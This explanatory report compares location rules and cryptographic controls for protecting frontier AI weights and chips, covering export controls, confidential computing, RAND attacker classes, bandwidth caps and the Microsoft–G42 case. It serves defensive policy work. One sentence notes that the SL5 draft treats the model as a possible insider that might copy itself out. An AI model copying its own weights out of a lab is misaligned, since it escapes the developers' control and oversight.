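# Securing frontier AI model weights and computing power: rules about location and rules about cryptographic control

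## What location rules and cryptographic controls each protect

A frontier AI model is one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. Its weights, the numbers it learned in training, are stored in files. It runs on machines containing AI chips, processors such as Nvidia's GPUs that specialise in the arithmetic of training and running large models. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model, alter it, and remove the safeguards its developer added.

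Developers and governments try to prevent that in two ways. A location-based approach restricts where weights or chips physically are. A control-based approach restricts who holds the keys and permissions, and relies on hardware that can prove facts about itself. These labels are only descriptive, and few writers on AI security use them as a pair. Real arrangements often combine both approaches.

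### Why weights and chips need different handling

Weights are expensive to produce but easy to copy. The research organisation RAND (2024) cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, not including the data and research behind each model. A thief avoids all these costs and, according to RAND, needs only two more things to use the stolen weights: the architecture (the structure of the calculations), which the thief might infer from the weights themselves, and the computing power to run the model.

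The computing power needed to run a frontier model can be modest. In July 2026 the Chinese lab Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion of them. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, puts the download at 1.56 terabytes, which would take about three and a half hours at one gigabit per second, or 21 minutes at ten. An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so about twenty could hold the whole model, with a few more for working space. *What you need to know about AI chips*, by the research group Epoch AI, gives the H100's price at its release in 2022 as $34,000, so twenty would have cost about $680,000.

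Copying also leaves the owner's file intact, so there may be no sign of it unless someone was watching the network or the access logs. Nobody can take a copy back once it has spread. RAND knew of one irreversible leak of a leading model, and possibly a second. None of this matters for a model like Kimi K3, because its developer gave the weights away and guarding one copy of a public file is pointless.

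The large size of weight files helps defenders. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it introduced what it called preliminary limits on how fast data can leave the computing environments that hold its weights. Anthropic explained that a file this large cannot leave quickly without creating unusual traffic, which security systems can then block. At an illustrative cap of ten megabits per second, a file the size of Kimi K3 would take about two weeks to transfer.

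Chips are much more like ordinary controlled goods, because a chip can only be in one place at a time and few companies can make one. TSMC, based mainly in Taiwan, makes nearly all leading-edge AI chips. Three companies make most of the specialised memory used in them, and only one company, the Dutch firm ASML, makes the most advanced machines for printing the circuits. Epoch AI found that four chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90% of the world's supply of the specialised memory and of one critical packaging process in 2025, measured by value.

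This concentration makes it possible to count AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million by late 2025, about half of them Nvidia's. Epoch AI's *AI chips* uses customs records and domestic production data to estimate that 72% of the computing power added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, including chips China makes itself. These estimates are national totals, so an inspector cannot use them to determine which building a given chip is in.

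Chips also need electricity and cooling to run. Each chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, so a cluster of 100,000 needs 100 megawatts for the chips alone, which is hard to hide. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, sums up the case for regulating computing power in three properties: outsiders can detect it, governments can exclude people from it, and it comes in measurable quantities. Model weights have none of these properties to the same degree. A terabyte of weights on a disk draws no noticeable power and looks like any other data.

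### One example of each approach

In a simple location rule, a government might let a company buy 10,000 AI chips on condition that they never leave a named country. The chips would work just as well across the border, so the rule's effect depends on somebody checking where they are and on what happens if one is missing. Location matters because it is the first in a longer series of checks. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that if governments in a treaty can account for nearly all AI chips and verify that those chips are doing something harmless, they can be confident that nobody is secretly developing dangerous AI. The paper also acknowledges that strong controls built into the chips might one day make it unnecessary to locate them.

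Under the control-based approach, a model file can be encrypted so that it opens only on approved machines. In *Hardware-Enabled Security*, a draft report from the US standards agency NIST, Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll (2026) demonstrate this with a model that makes predictions from sample health data, which they encrypted and put on a machine rented from Microsoft's cloud. The machine receives the decryption key only after it supplies proof of its identity and the software it is running. They suggest releasing a key only if the model version is approved, the firmware is up to date and the hardware is verified. None of these conditions depends on the machine's location. Without the key, a thief could not use the encrypted file in any country.

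The small demonstration ran on an ordinary processor rather than the clusters of AI chips that serve a frontier model. It shows how the components work together but provides little evidence of how hard this would be at scale.

### Encryption at rest, in transit and in use

Data needs protection at rest on a disk, in transit across a network, and in use while a processor computes with it. Strong encryption works well for the first two. Someone who steals the disk or taps the cable cannot read the data without the key, so the owner then has to protect the key.

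Data is hardest to protect while it is in use. Running a model means repeatedly multiplying its weights with the user's input, and the chip ordinarily has to read those numbers to multiply them. Homomorphic encryption, a branch of cryptography, allows computation on data that stays encrypted, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) judges it too immature for AI at the scale and speed required. So the weights must at some point be readable inside a machine. If the developer rents that machine, or if it is in another country, a host has physical possession of it. The host is the company or state that holds the building and its contents.

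Confidential computing aims to let a machine process data that its operator cannot read. It has four parts that come up often.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-protected area where computation runs. The processor encrypts the TEE's memory and blocks all other software on the machine from accessing it, including the operating system and the hypervisor, the program that divides one computer among several customers. TEEs were first developed for general-purpose processors. Some AI chips, including the H100, now support them directly, which matters because a large model's weights are ultimately loaded onto AI chips.

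Attestation lets a remote party check that a TEE is real. The hardware produces a signed statement that identifies the processor and its firmware and includes a fingerprint of the loaded software. The recipient checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the one it expected. If somebody has swapped in a program that copies the weights out, the fingerprints should differ.

A chip's signature is only as trustworthy as the key that produces it. That key and the circuitry behind the chip's signed statements are its root of trust, and the manufacturer normally certifies them. ANSSI's *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from the French cybersecurity agency, describes how a user follows a chain of certificates from the chip's signature back to the manufacturer's public root. The user therefore doesn't need to trust the host's software but still has to trust the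 manufacturer. ANSSI points out that the technology offers no defence against a manufacturer that turns hostile or comes under the control of a state.

Finally, the key broker is the service that checks an attestation and then releases or refuses a decryption key. The model's owner writes the policy that the broker applies. Whoever runs the broker and has custody of the keys ultimately decides whether the model runs, and in principle they can be on a different continent from the chips.

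RAND strongly recommends confidential computing for models that need SL4 or SL5, the top two of its five security levels, which are meant to withstand attacks by capable states.

### How US export control works

Most location rules for AI chips so far come from export controls. The most influential are the US controls, run by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). An export needs a licence only if the rules require one, which depends on the item, destination, recipient and intended use. Advanced AI chips above set performance thresholds need a licence for certain destinations. The rules can also apply after a product has left the United States. Sending it from one foreign country to another is a re-export, which may need its own licence.

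Under *15 C.F.R. § 734.13*, exports include shipments and transmissions out of the country, and also releases of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. BIS's *Deemed Exports* treats such a release, called a deemed export, as an export to that person's country of nationality, with exemptions for permanent residents and people with protected status. According to BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, a company needs a licence if it intends to transfer controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States and sending the same technology to that person's home country would require one. Separate BIS guidance, *Deemed exports*, covers the equivalent abroad, where a national of a third country receives controlled US technology. A data centre that employs engineers from several countries could be subject to these rules without moving any machines.

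Export law contains rules about access and encryption as well as borders. Under BIS's *§ 734.18 Activities that are not exports, reexports, or transfers*, sending, taking or storing unclassified technology or software does not count as an export if it meets two conditions, one cryptographic and one geographic. It must be encrypted from end to end to a recognised standard, and nobody may intentionally store it in a Country Group D:5 country, meaning one under a US arms embargo. Being able to reach the encrypted file does not count as a release either. Under a companion rule, if a transfer would need authorisation, so does handing over keys or other access information with the knowledge that this would release the contents.

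If a model's weights count as controlled technology or software, the exemption is useful for sending, taking and storing them, but its wording does not cover computing with them. A company that wants to run such a model abroad would therefore be unwise to rely on this clause alone. The exemption and the cryptography are both limited because running the model requires the weights to be readable where the chip is.

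### Three tests for any measure

Anyone approving or designing one of these arrangements can ask whether it reduces theft, whether an outsider can verify it, and whether anyone can enforce it in another state's territory. A measure may do well on one of these criteria and badly on the others.

A rule that chips must stay in a named country does not protect the weights from theft, because a thief can copy the file without moving a chip. The rule can limit how much use the thief gets from the copy, but the arithmetic above suggests that this helps less than one might hope. About twenty chips are enough to run one copy of a very large model, though serving millions of people or training a successor takes vastly more. Encrypting the file protects against theft directly, provided that the encryption holds and no readable copy exists elsewhere. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example of an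 insecure backup, which would defeat the whole scheme.

An outsider here is someone who does not control the machines and has no particular reason to believe the people who do, such as a licensing official or a foreign government. Export controls serve outsiders poorly. Ansari observes that the controls presuppose an ability to check who is using a chip after its sale, detect diversion through third countries, and stop restricted parties from renting equivalent computing power, but do not provide it. Attestation improves on this by giving outsiders signed evidence, but that evidence covers one machine at one moment and cannot reveal machines that never report. Ansari proposes a standard taken from international nuclear inspections, under which it is enough that tampering leaves evidence, even if a determined state could still tamper.

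Location rules and cryptographic controls differ most in how they can be enforced abroad. Once the chips are in another state, the government that licensed them can punish the exporter or refuse the next shipment, but it cannot send officers in to collect the hardware. A key broker at home can withhold the next key without the host's permission, but the host still has the machine. ANSSI notes that hardware vendors explicitly exclude physical attacks from the protection they claim for their TEEs, and a host government has unrestricted physical access.

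ANSSI advises users who fear a targeted attack by their provider to choose a provider they can trust or run their own physically protected hardware, and to add confidential computing as a further layer. For a frontier model hosted abroad, that would mean encrypting the weights, keeping the key broker under the developer's control, and housing the chips in a guarded building in a country the developer has reason to trust.

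## Working out who could steal the weights, and how

How much protection a model needs depends on who might try to steal it. Encrypting the weights and guarding the building will stop a hobbyist and most criminals, but may do little against an intelligence agency that has recruited one of the engineers. A threat assessment therefore covers the attackers first, then the ways they could reach the weights, and finally the measures to use against them.

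Much of the vocabulary for doing this with AI comes from RAND's 2024 study of model weights. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including national security officials and security staff at frontier AI companies, and compiled 38 attack vectors, meaning techniques that bring a thief closer to the weights. They range from guessing passwords and bribing staff to an armed break-in. RAND included a technique if there was evidence of its use in the real world, if several experts vouched for cases that never became public, or if most of the experts who commented on it thought it new but likely.

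### Five classes of attacker

RAND classifies attackers by the resources behind a single operation, which it calls operational capacity (OC). *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND study on protecting research ideas, reproduces the definitions. Each class has a matching security level (SL), so a system at SL3 can probably stop an OC3 operation.

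| Class | People and time | Budget up to | Typical attackers | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | SL1 |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks | $10,000 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or one insider | $1 million | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
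| OC4 | 100 specialists, a year | $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies | SL4 |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years | $1 billion | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | SL5 |

The budgets can understate what states are able to do. A state that already owns hacking tools and listening posts pays little extra to use them again, so RAND warns against judging an attack by the cost of building everything from scratch.

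RAND then had experts score how feasible each technique is for each class, from 1 to 5. The scores assume that the target is an average technology company with SL1 defences, and an attack counts as a success if it gets the thief closer to the weights, even if other steps remain. Each score also applies to a single operation, while RAND believes the most capable states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year. If ten such operations targeted one laboratory and each had an independent 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 40%.

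Eight of the 38 techniques scored as infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5. A company that plans only for criminals can ignore those eight. The experts largely agreed about what weaker attackers can do but disagreed much more about states, especially over side-channel attacks, which recover secrets from things like a machine's timing or radio emissions, and over whether states have large stocks of software flaws unknown to the vendor. The scores for OC4 and OC5 are rough averages of those conflicting views, so a licensing official should not treat them as measurements.

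### What the security levels require

Each level adds to the one below. SL1 and SL2 are mostly ordinary good practice, such as prompt software updates, hardware login keys and storing weights only on servers. SL2 does not cover insider threats, although RAND considers insiders one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. SL3 reduces the number of people with access and requires them to use the model through software that makes the weights hard to copy. SL4 moves critical protections from software into hardware and requires four independent layers of defence, up from two at SL3. SL5 requires eight, and keeps weights not in production use on a network with no outside connection.

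In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet achievable, and expected that companies would need help from national security agencies to reach it. Some of its experts thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation, while others thought the SL3 measures would be enough against everyone. The experts also disagreed about access to the weights. Some insisted on limiting it to a few dozen people at most, while others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

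In a May 2025 conference talk, *Security*, Thiergart (2025) estimated that most frontier laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, that a few might have started on SL4, and that some were well behind. No laboratory had publicly stated its level at the time. The estimate was one well-placed person's impression, and an official assessing a particular company would need evidence from that company.

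### The SL5 Standard

Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security engineers from frontier laboratories, government specialists and data centre companies. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), the group's first draft standard, came out in March. It adapts NIST SP 800-53, a US government catalogue of security controls, so an organisation that already uses the catalogue can see exactly what SL5 adds. The online edition (*SL5 Standard for AI Security*, 2026), updated in June, has 43 controls in ten families, such as access control and supply chain risk.

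The draft assumes an attacker in RAND's OC5 class, with a budget of up to $1 billion. It covers more than weights, because a rival could also learn from stolen research code, plant harmful training data, or collect a model's outputs to imitate it. Thiergart and colleagues also count the model as a possible insider that might try to copy itself out, though the draft has no measures specifically for that threat yet.

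The task force wants laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. The draft starts with facilities and hardware because a company can't rebuild a data centre or redesign a chip in six months.

The building requirements draw on the rules for rooms where US intelligence agencies handle their most sensitive material. Walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier with radio shielding, and windows are banned unless safety codes require them. People enter through a pair of interlocking doors, and two cleared people must be present at all times. The chips need memory that other software on the machine cannot read, encrypted links to other chips, and protection against tampering. Thiergart and colleagues note that Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on a separate processor for some of these functions. A laboratory has to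 press chip designers for such features while a chip is being designed, years before it can buy one.

The draft is written mainly for a laboratory that is close to automating its own research. Such a laboratory would get more value from using its best model internally than from selling access to it, so it could disconnect the model from the internet, which a company serving the public cannot do. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes purpose-built SL5 sites for running trained models, divided by data diodes, which let data pass in only one direction. The drawbacks are limited connectivity and software that operators cannot readily change.

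Both documents are designs, so they provide little evidence that SL5 works in practice. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help.

### Five routes to the weights

Grouping the ways of stealing weights into five routes makes it easier to choose between location rules and cryptographic controls. The table compares two measures: moving the machines to a site in the developer's own country, and encrypting the weights with keys held by someone other than the host.

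| Route | What a domestic site changes | What encryption with outside key custody changes | What neither changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote intrusion | Little, since attackers arrive over the network; home agencies may find it easier to help | Files copied from disks or cables are unreadable | An intruder may control software that is allowed to use the decrypted weights |
| Insiders | The developer can vet and supervise staff under home law | The host's staff see only encrypted files; a rule that two people must approve each key release stops a lone thief | Some of the developer's own staff need real access |
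| Supply chain | Inspectors can check deliveries, but many parts still come from abroad | Attestation can expose altered software or firmware | A backdoor in the chip or in the key software defeats both |
| Physical access by the host | The host answers to home courts | Stolen disks and switched-off machines yield only encrypted files | The weights must be readable inside a running chip, which a host can attack |
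| Legal compulsion by a host state | A foreign state loses its power over the site; the home state keeps its own | The operator cannot surrender a key it does not hold | A state can still give orders to any key holder within its reach |

Legal compulsion is a separate threat because a state can order a company to hand something over without hacking anything. The location of the keys then matters as much as the location of the chips. If the company running the key broker has offices or staff in the host country, the host state can pressure them. It can also seize the machines, whoever has the keys. RAND adds that weights are much harder to protect in countries whose intelligence services have a history of operating against organisations on their own soil. Moving a data centre home therefore helps only if the home state is more trustworthy than the foreign one, which a customer or an allied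 government may dispute.

The choice of country matters least for remote intrusion. RAND gives the example of LastPass, a password manager company. The breach began with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer, which the software's vendor had fixed more than two years earlier. Moving the company's servers would not have prevented it. Encryption helps more, but it makes the key broker a target, because an intruder who can change the broker's policy could approve their own machine.

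Strong protection against one route of theft does not make up for weak protection against another, a point RAND makes about its categories of attack. The same applies to copies, since stealing the weights is only as hard as stealing the least protected copy. An assessor should therefore go through the five routes for every place the weights are readable, including training clusters, research machines, the public service and any customer's building.

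### What intruders and insiders have taken

The best-documented insider case is that of Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* summarises the trial evidence. Between about May 2022 and April 2023, Ding uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential documents to a personal Google Cloud account. In December 2023, less than two weeks before resigning, Ding downloaded them to a personal computer. The documents described Google's AI chips, its networking hardware, and the software that combines thousands of chips into one supercomputer. The trade secrets in the case did not include model weights.

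A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts because the evidence did not show that Ding intended the theft to benefit China's government or knew that it would (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The trade secret convictions stood. The sentence was one day less than a year in prison, plus nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). The US State Department later imposed sanctions on Ding's business network, and Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

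Neither approach would have done much to stop Ding, who worked for an American company and had a legitimate reason to read confidential material. Two thousand pages are also a tiny amount of data compared with a model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues explain that a thief with the weights and enough chips has a working model immediately, while a thief with research ideas or designs needs computing power and skilled engineers to build something from them. However, the ideas or designs may be useful for several generations of models.

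Outside security researchers have also broken into a frontier laboratory. In July 2026 a company called Hacktron got into OpenAI with help from Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5. Jungco (2026), in *Claude Opus 5 Helped Researchers Breach OpenAI in 72 Hours*, reports that the researchers combined a flaw in a forum with a weakness in OpenAI's single sign-on, the system that lets staff use one login for many services. Hacktron says the attack compromised several employees' ChatGPT accounts, in an account quoted in Slashdot's *Gemini Breached Three Outside Systems, and Claude-Using Researchers Breached OpenAI* (2026). The team also reached an internal code repository before telling OpenAI about the flaws, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic's Claude helped cybersecurity researchers breach OpenAI* (2026). There is no public report that the team took weights, but a thief with access to the code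 might learn how the model works or where the company keeps its weights.

Hacktron's intrusion took less than 72 hours, which raises a problem for RAND's framework. The framework classifies attackers by people, months and dollars, and experts scored its classes before AI agents could do much of the work. Hacktron reportedly gained access to employees' accounts and internal code, so the case does not show that a small team could steal a frontier model's weights. But it suggests that assessors should be wary of treating a 2024 budget threshold as the current cost of an attack.

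### Whether anyone has stolen frontier weights

No theft of a closed frontier model's weights is publicly known as of early December 2026. The two leaks that RAND counted involved models from Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024. In both cases the developer had given copies to outsiders and one of those copies spread, so neither leak required breaking into a laboratory.

This silence is good evidence only about thieves who would publish the weights or demand a ransom, since their thefts would soon become known. An intelligence agency would keep quiet, and the laboratory would not find its file missing, because the agency would have taken a copy. According to RAND, most long-running intrusions by sophisticated groups go undiscovered for years. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said the vast majority of the major state attacks they knew of had never become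 public.

For example, suppose an assessor starts with a 20% chance that a certain kind of attacker has stolen a model. If 90% of such thefts would have become public by now, the absence of public reports lowers the estimate to about 2%. If only 10% would have, it lowers the estimate to about 18%, so the assessor has learned almost nothing. A government deciding whether to require SL4 or SL5 is in the second situation, and should base its decision on what states can do and what they would gain.

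### Limits on outgoing bandwidth

Large files are slow to steal over a network. The time needed to copy one is its size in bits divided by the speed of the connection. A one-terabyte model is 8 trillion bits, so copying it takes about 22 hours at 100 megabits per second and about 93 days at 1 megabit per second.

A laboratory can use this by capping the rate at which data leaves the machines that hold its weights, as Anthropic did when it launched Claude Opus 4. An intruder who has beaten every other defence then has to stay hidden for the weeks or months it takes to copy the weights out. The cap works best alongside monitoring, because the security team has to notice the theft before it finishes. It also needs to be enforced in hardware, because an intruder who controls the software could remove a software cap. RAND includes hardware-enforced limits in SL4, and Thiergart and colleagues make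 them the last line of defence in the SL5 draft, meant to work even if nobody detects the intruder.

Anyone judging such a scheme needs to know the cap, the number of exits it covers, and the size of the smallest useful copy of the model. Engineers often shrink a model by storing each weight less precisely, with some loss of quality. A thief inside the network who could shrink the file to a quarter of its size would cut the time needed to get it out from 93 days to 23.

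RAND's experts argued heatedly about these limits. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to it. Who is right depends partly on what the model is used for. If an English word takes about six bytes, one megabit per second carries roughly 20,000 words per second, which is plenty for a research team reading a model's answers. A public service sending ten words per second to each of a million people would need about 480 megabits per second. A thief who could use all that capacity could copy the terabyte in under five hours.

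Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the method works only if the model is much larger than the outputs that must leave. They suggest keeping systems that need a lot of data inside the protected area, and removing the model's intermediate reasoning before sending out its answers. The cap also makes it harder to train a model across several sites, because the sites have to exchange large amounts of data. The draft doesn't allow direct network links between these protected areas, so anything too large for the cap has to travel on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues admit this may make such training infeasible.

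A bandwidth cap does not protect small secrets. Thiergart points out that the ideas behind a model can fit into a few lines of code. Those lines would pass through the tightest practical limit in a fraction of a second. A cap also does not stop a host with physical access from carrying a drive out of the building. Against such a host, the developer has to rely on encryption and on guards who do not work for the host.

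## Deciding where weights and chips may sit

A developer can avoid some of these attackers by choosing where to put the weights and chips. Governments make the same choice for whole industries by writing location rules. Besides listing the permitted countries, such a rule has to define which chips and models it covers, how many chips may go to each place, who may own and run them, what they may be used for, and what the operator has to prove.

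### How the AI Diffusion Rule worked

The United States tried to settle all of these questions in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). The Biden administration issued it in January, a week before leaving office, and the next administration dropped it before companies had to comply. It is still useful to anyone writing a location rule because it covered both chips and weights and spelled out the conditions for each. It divided countries into three groups.

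| Destination | Advanced chips | Weights of the most advanced closed models |
|---|---|---|
| The United States and 18 partners, including Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom | Few limits for companies based in this group | Companies based in this group could receive them |
| Most other countries, including the United Arab Emirates (UAE) | A national cap for 2025 to 2027, with separate allowances for approved operators | Only at secure sites run by companies based in the first group |
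| Countries under a US arms embargo, such as China, and Macau | BIS would normally refuse a licence | No exemption, and BIS would normally refuse companies based there |

BIS set the caps in total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. A buyer in most countries could import up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) put that at roughly 1,700 advanced chips, and these small orders did not count towards the national cap. At the same rate, the national cap of 790 million TPP comes to about 50,000 chips. A government that gave the United States security assurances could have its cap doubled.

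One of these exempt orders would have supplied enough chips to run dozens of copies of a stolen model the size of Kimi K3, so the caps limited large-scale training and service rather than the use of stolen weights.

Large operators could avoid the national caps by applying to BIS for approval. An approved company from the first group could build in most of the world if it kept at least 75% of its computing power in first-group countries and no more than 7% in any one country outside them. US companies also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States. A US company with a million identical chips could therefore have placed up to 500,000 abroad, including up to 250,000 outside the first group, of which up to 70,000 could be in the UAE.

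Companies from other countries could apply for approval one country at a time if their government had an arrangement with the United States. Their allowance started at about 40,000 chips per country in early 2025 and rose to about 320,000 in 2027. They also had to explain how they would verify that chips had not left the country, for example by timing signals to nearby servers.

### How it handled model weights

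The control on weights covered closed models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, according to Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025). Published weights were exempt. The threshold could also rise, because BIS would not control a closed model trained with less computing power than it would take to match the best published model. For instance, if matching that model took 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> would no longer need a licence.

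This avoided guarding the weights of models that were no better than those anyone could download for free. But the number of training operations is only a rough guide to what a model can do. Developers keep finding ways to train more capable models with the same computing power, so a threshold that at first covers every dangerous model can later miss some.

The operator's nationality mattered more than where the weights were stored. A US company could have stored its own controlled weights at a site it ran in the UAE, if the site met the security conditions. An Emirati company would normally have been refused the same weights, even for a neighboring site. BIS also claimed authority over weights produced abroad on US-controlled chips, so a developer could not avoid the rule by training the model in another country.

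Approved operators could not train a controlled model outside the first group without permission, but they could run one there for customers. They could also fine-tune it (train it further for a particular purpose) with up to 25% of the operations used to train the original. For a model trained with 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, that limit was 10<sup>26</sup>, which was also the rule's threshold for controlling a new model.

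The security conditions for storing weights abroad covered the building, the network and the staff:

- The data centre had to meet the US government's standard for its most sensitive unclassified cloud systems. An accredited outside assessor had to certify this every year.
- The server rooms could have no windows, and the site needed either round-the-clock patrols or an alarm system with a 15-minute response.
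- Weights had to be on machines that no other organisation used, and operators had to limit how fast data could leave through every interface.
- An interface fast enough to leak the weights within six months had to be a narrow, reviewed one. For a one-terabyte model, that means anything above about half a megabit per second.
- Operators had to vet staff, run a programme against insider threats, and exclude anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of an embargoed country.

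An inspector or assessor can check most of these conditions. A requirement to have "procedures in place to address and prevent seizure of chips" is less convincing, because no company procedure can stop a host state that sends in soldiers.

### What replaced it

The rule's compliance date was 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it (Reed Smith, *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule*, 2025). The announcement followed protests from industry and from US partners and allies (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The text remained in the regulations for another 18 months, which left companies unsure whether parts of it still applied.

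The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally removed it on 19 November 2026 with a new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The rule took effect at once, although BIS is taking comments until January 2027. It uses the term "Super Intelligence" for AI, following an executive order, so anyone searching the regulations will need both terms.

For chips, the rule removes the worldwide caps and restores the older licence requirements, which cover countries that the United States lists for national security, missile technology or arms embargo reasons. It extends them to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on. US companies can still send chips to their own operations in those five countries without a licence if they meet reporting requirements.

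The largest change concerns remote access. BIS had held since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not import a chip could therefore rent one in a third country. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that supplies more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China or another embargoed country. That is about 760 chips at the White House's rate.

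Morrison Foerster explains that the limit applies to linked data centres as a group, so an operator cannot stay under it by dividing a customer's work among connected sites. It also applies if a data centre takes on such customers after its chips arrive. Existing operators have 90 days to get a licence. Services that recommend products or social media posts are exempt, so an operator or inspector has to know both who owns a customer and what that customer is computing.

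The new rule removes the export category that the AI Diffusion Rule created for model weights. No US export category now specifically covers weights, although general controls on technology and end uses can still apply. As of December 2026, the developer of a closed model therefore largely decides where to keep the weights, subject to any conditions in the chip licences.

### Microsoft and G42 in the UAE

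The UAE is the best-documented test of these choices. US companies want to build there, and BIS has required licences for the chips throughout. Microsoft runs its own data centres in the country and has invested $1.5 billion in G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company whose chairman is the UAE's national security adviser.

In November 2025 Microsoft announced that the Commerce Department had approved new licences in September for shipping chips to the UAE. They covered computing power equal to 60,400 of Nvidia's older A100 chips, in the form of much faster GB300s. Some press reports, including the Associated Press' *Microsoft to send Nvidia’s top AI chips to the UAE* (2025), gave this as more than 60,000 chips, but the number of physical chips is far smaller. Earlier licences had let Microsoft build up the equivalent of 21,500 A100s in the country, so the new ones would nearly quadruple its capacity.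 An inspector needs the number and serial numbers of the actual chips, because A100 equivalents measure computing power and can't be physically counted.

Microsoft uses these chips to offer models from OpenAI and Anthropic, among others, so some closed weights are already in use in the UAE. Microsoft does not say which models, or how it protects their files.

BIS does not normally publish the conditions in its licences. Microsoft describes the conditions in its own licences as stringent but does not list who may enter its buildings or train a model there. It does outline a 2024 agreement with G42, drawn up in consultation with the US and UAE governments, which commits the two companies to meet or exceed US standards on cybersecurity, physical security, export controls and customer checks.

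G42 described its own safeguards, which it calls its Regulated Technology Environment, in more detail while it was asking Washington for chips. According to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025), the company says it screens workers, visitors and customers, and bars Chinese nationals from working at its data centres. It says it also monitors its machines for patterns that might mean a customer is training a model large enough to raise security concerns.

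The table sorts the main conditions by whether they govern place or access, and gives what someone outside the two companies could confirm.

| Condition | Place or access | What an outsider could confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft puts the licensed chips in its own UAE data centres | Place | An inspector could count them on a visit, but would need remote checks between visits |
| G42 uses only hardware made in Western countries | Neither; it reduces supply chain risk | Invoices and part numbers, but not a flaw hidden inside a component |
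| G42 separates its computing machines from cameras and cooling systems | Access | The layout on the day of a visit |
| G42 bars Chinese nationals from working at its data centres, and screens workers and visitors | Access | Staff and visitor records, if G42 opens them; not a person's loyalties |
| G42 screens customers | Access | Customer lists, though hidden owners are hard to trace |
| G42 watches for large training runs | Access | Only what G42's logs show, unless the hardware signs them |

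The rule about where the chips go is the easiest to check, and it is reported in The Standard's *Microsoft to invest over US$15bn in UAE*, from a Reuters interview. Most of the other rules govern access, and an outsider has to rely on G42's records to check them. The AI Diffusion Rule would have given BIS more ways to check compliance, including chip inventories twice a year and the right to review records on site. A licensing official can put similar terms in an individual licence, but other governments and the public will not be able to see whether the licence includes them.

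The United States approved chips for Microsoft first, and in November 2025 the Emirati company G42 was still waiting for its licences, according to Semafor's *Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval ‘first step’ for Emirati access* (2025). Late that year the United States approved exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to G42 and to Humain, a Saudi company, provided that both met strict security and reporting requirements, as CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil* describes. The choice of operator matters because the United States can punish Microsoft under its own law, whereas G42 has close ties to the host state and so has less reason to resist an order from its government.

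### The case for keeping frontier weights at home

In *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), the Washington think tank Brookings describes four risks of building data centers overseas: theft or sabotage, the host country's legal powers, long-term dependence on the host, and physical attack. It considers these risks most serious at sites that develop new models. Such sites hold training data and research software as well as weights, and losing one could quickly set a country back.

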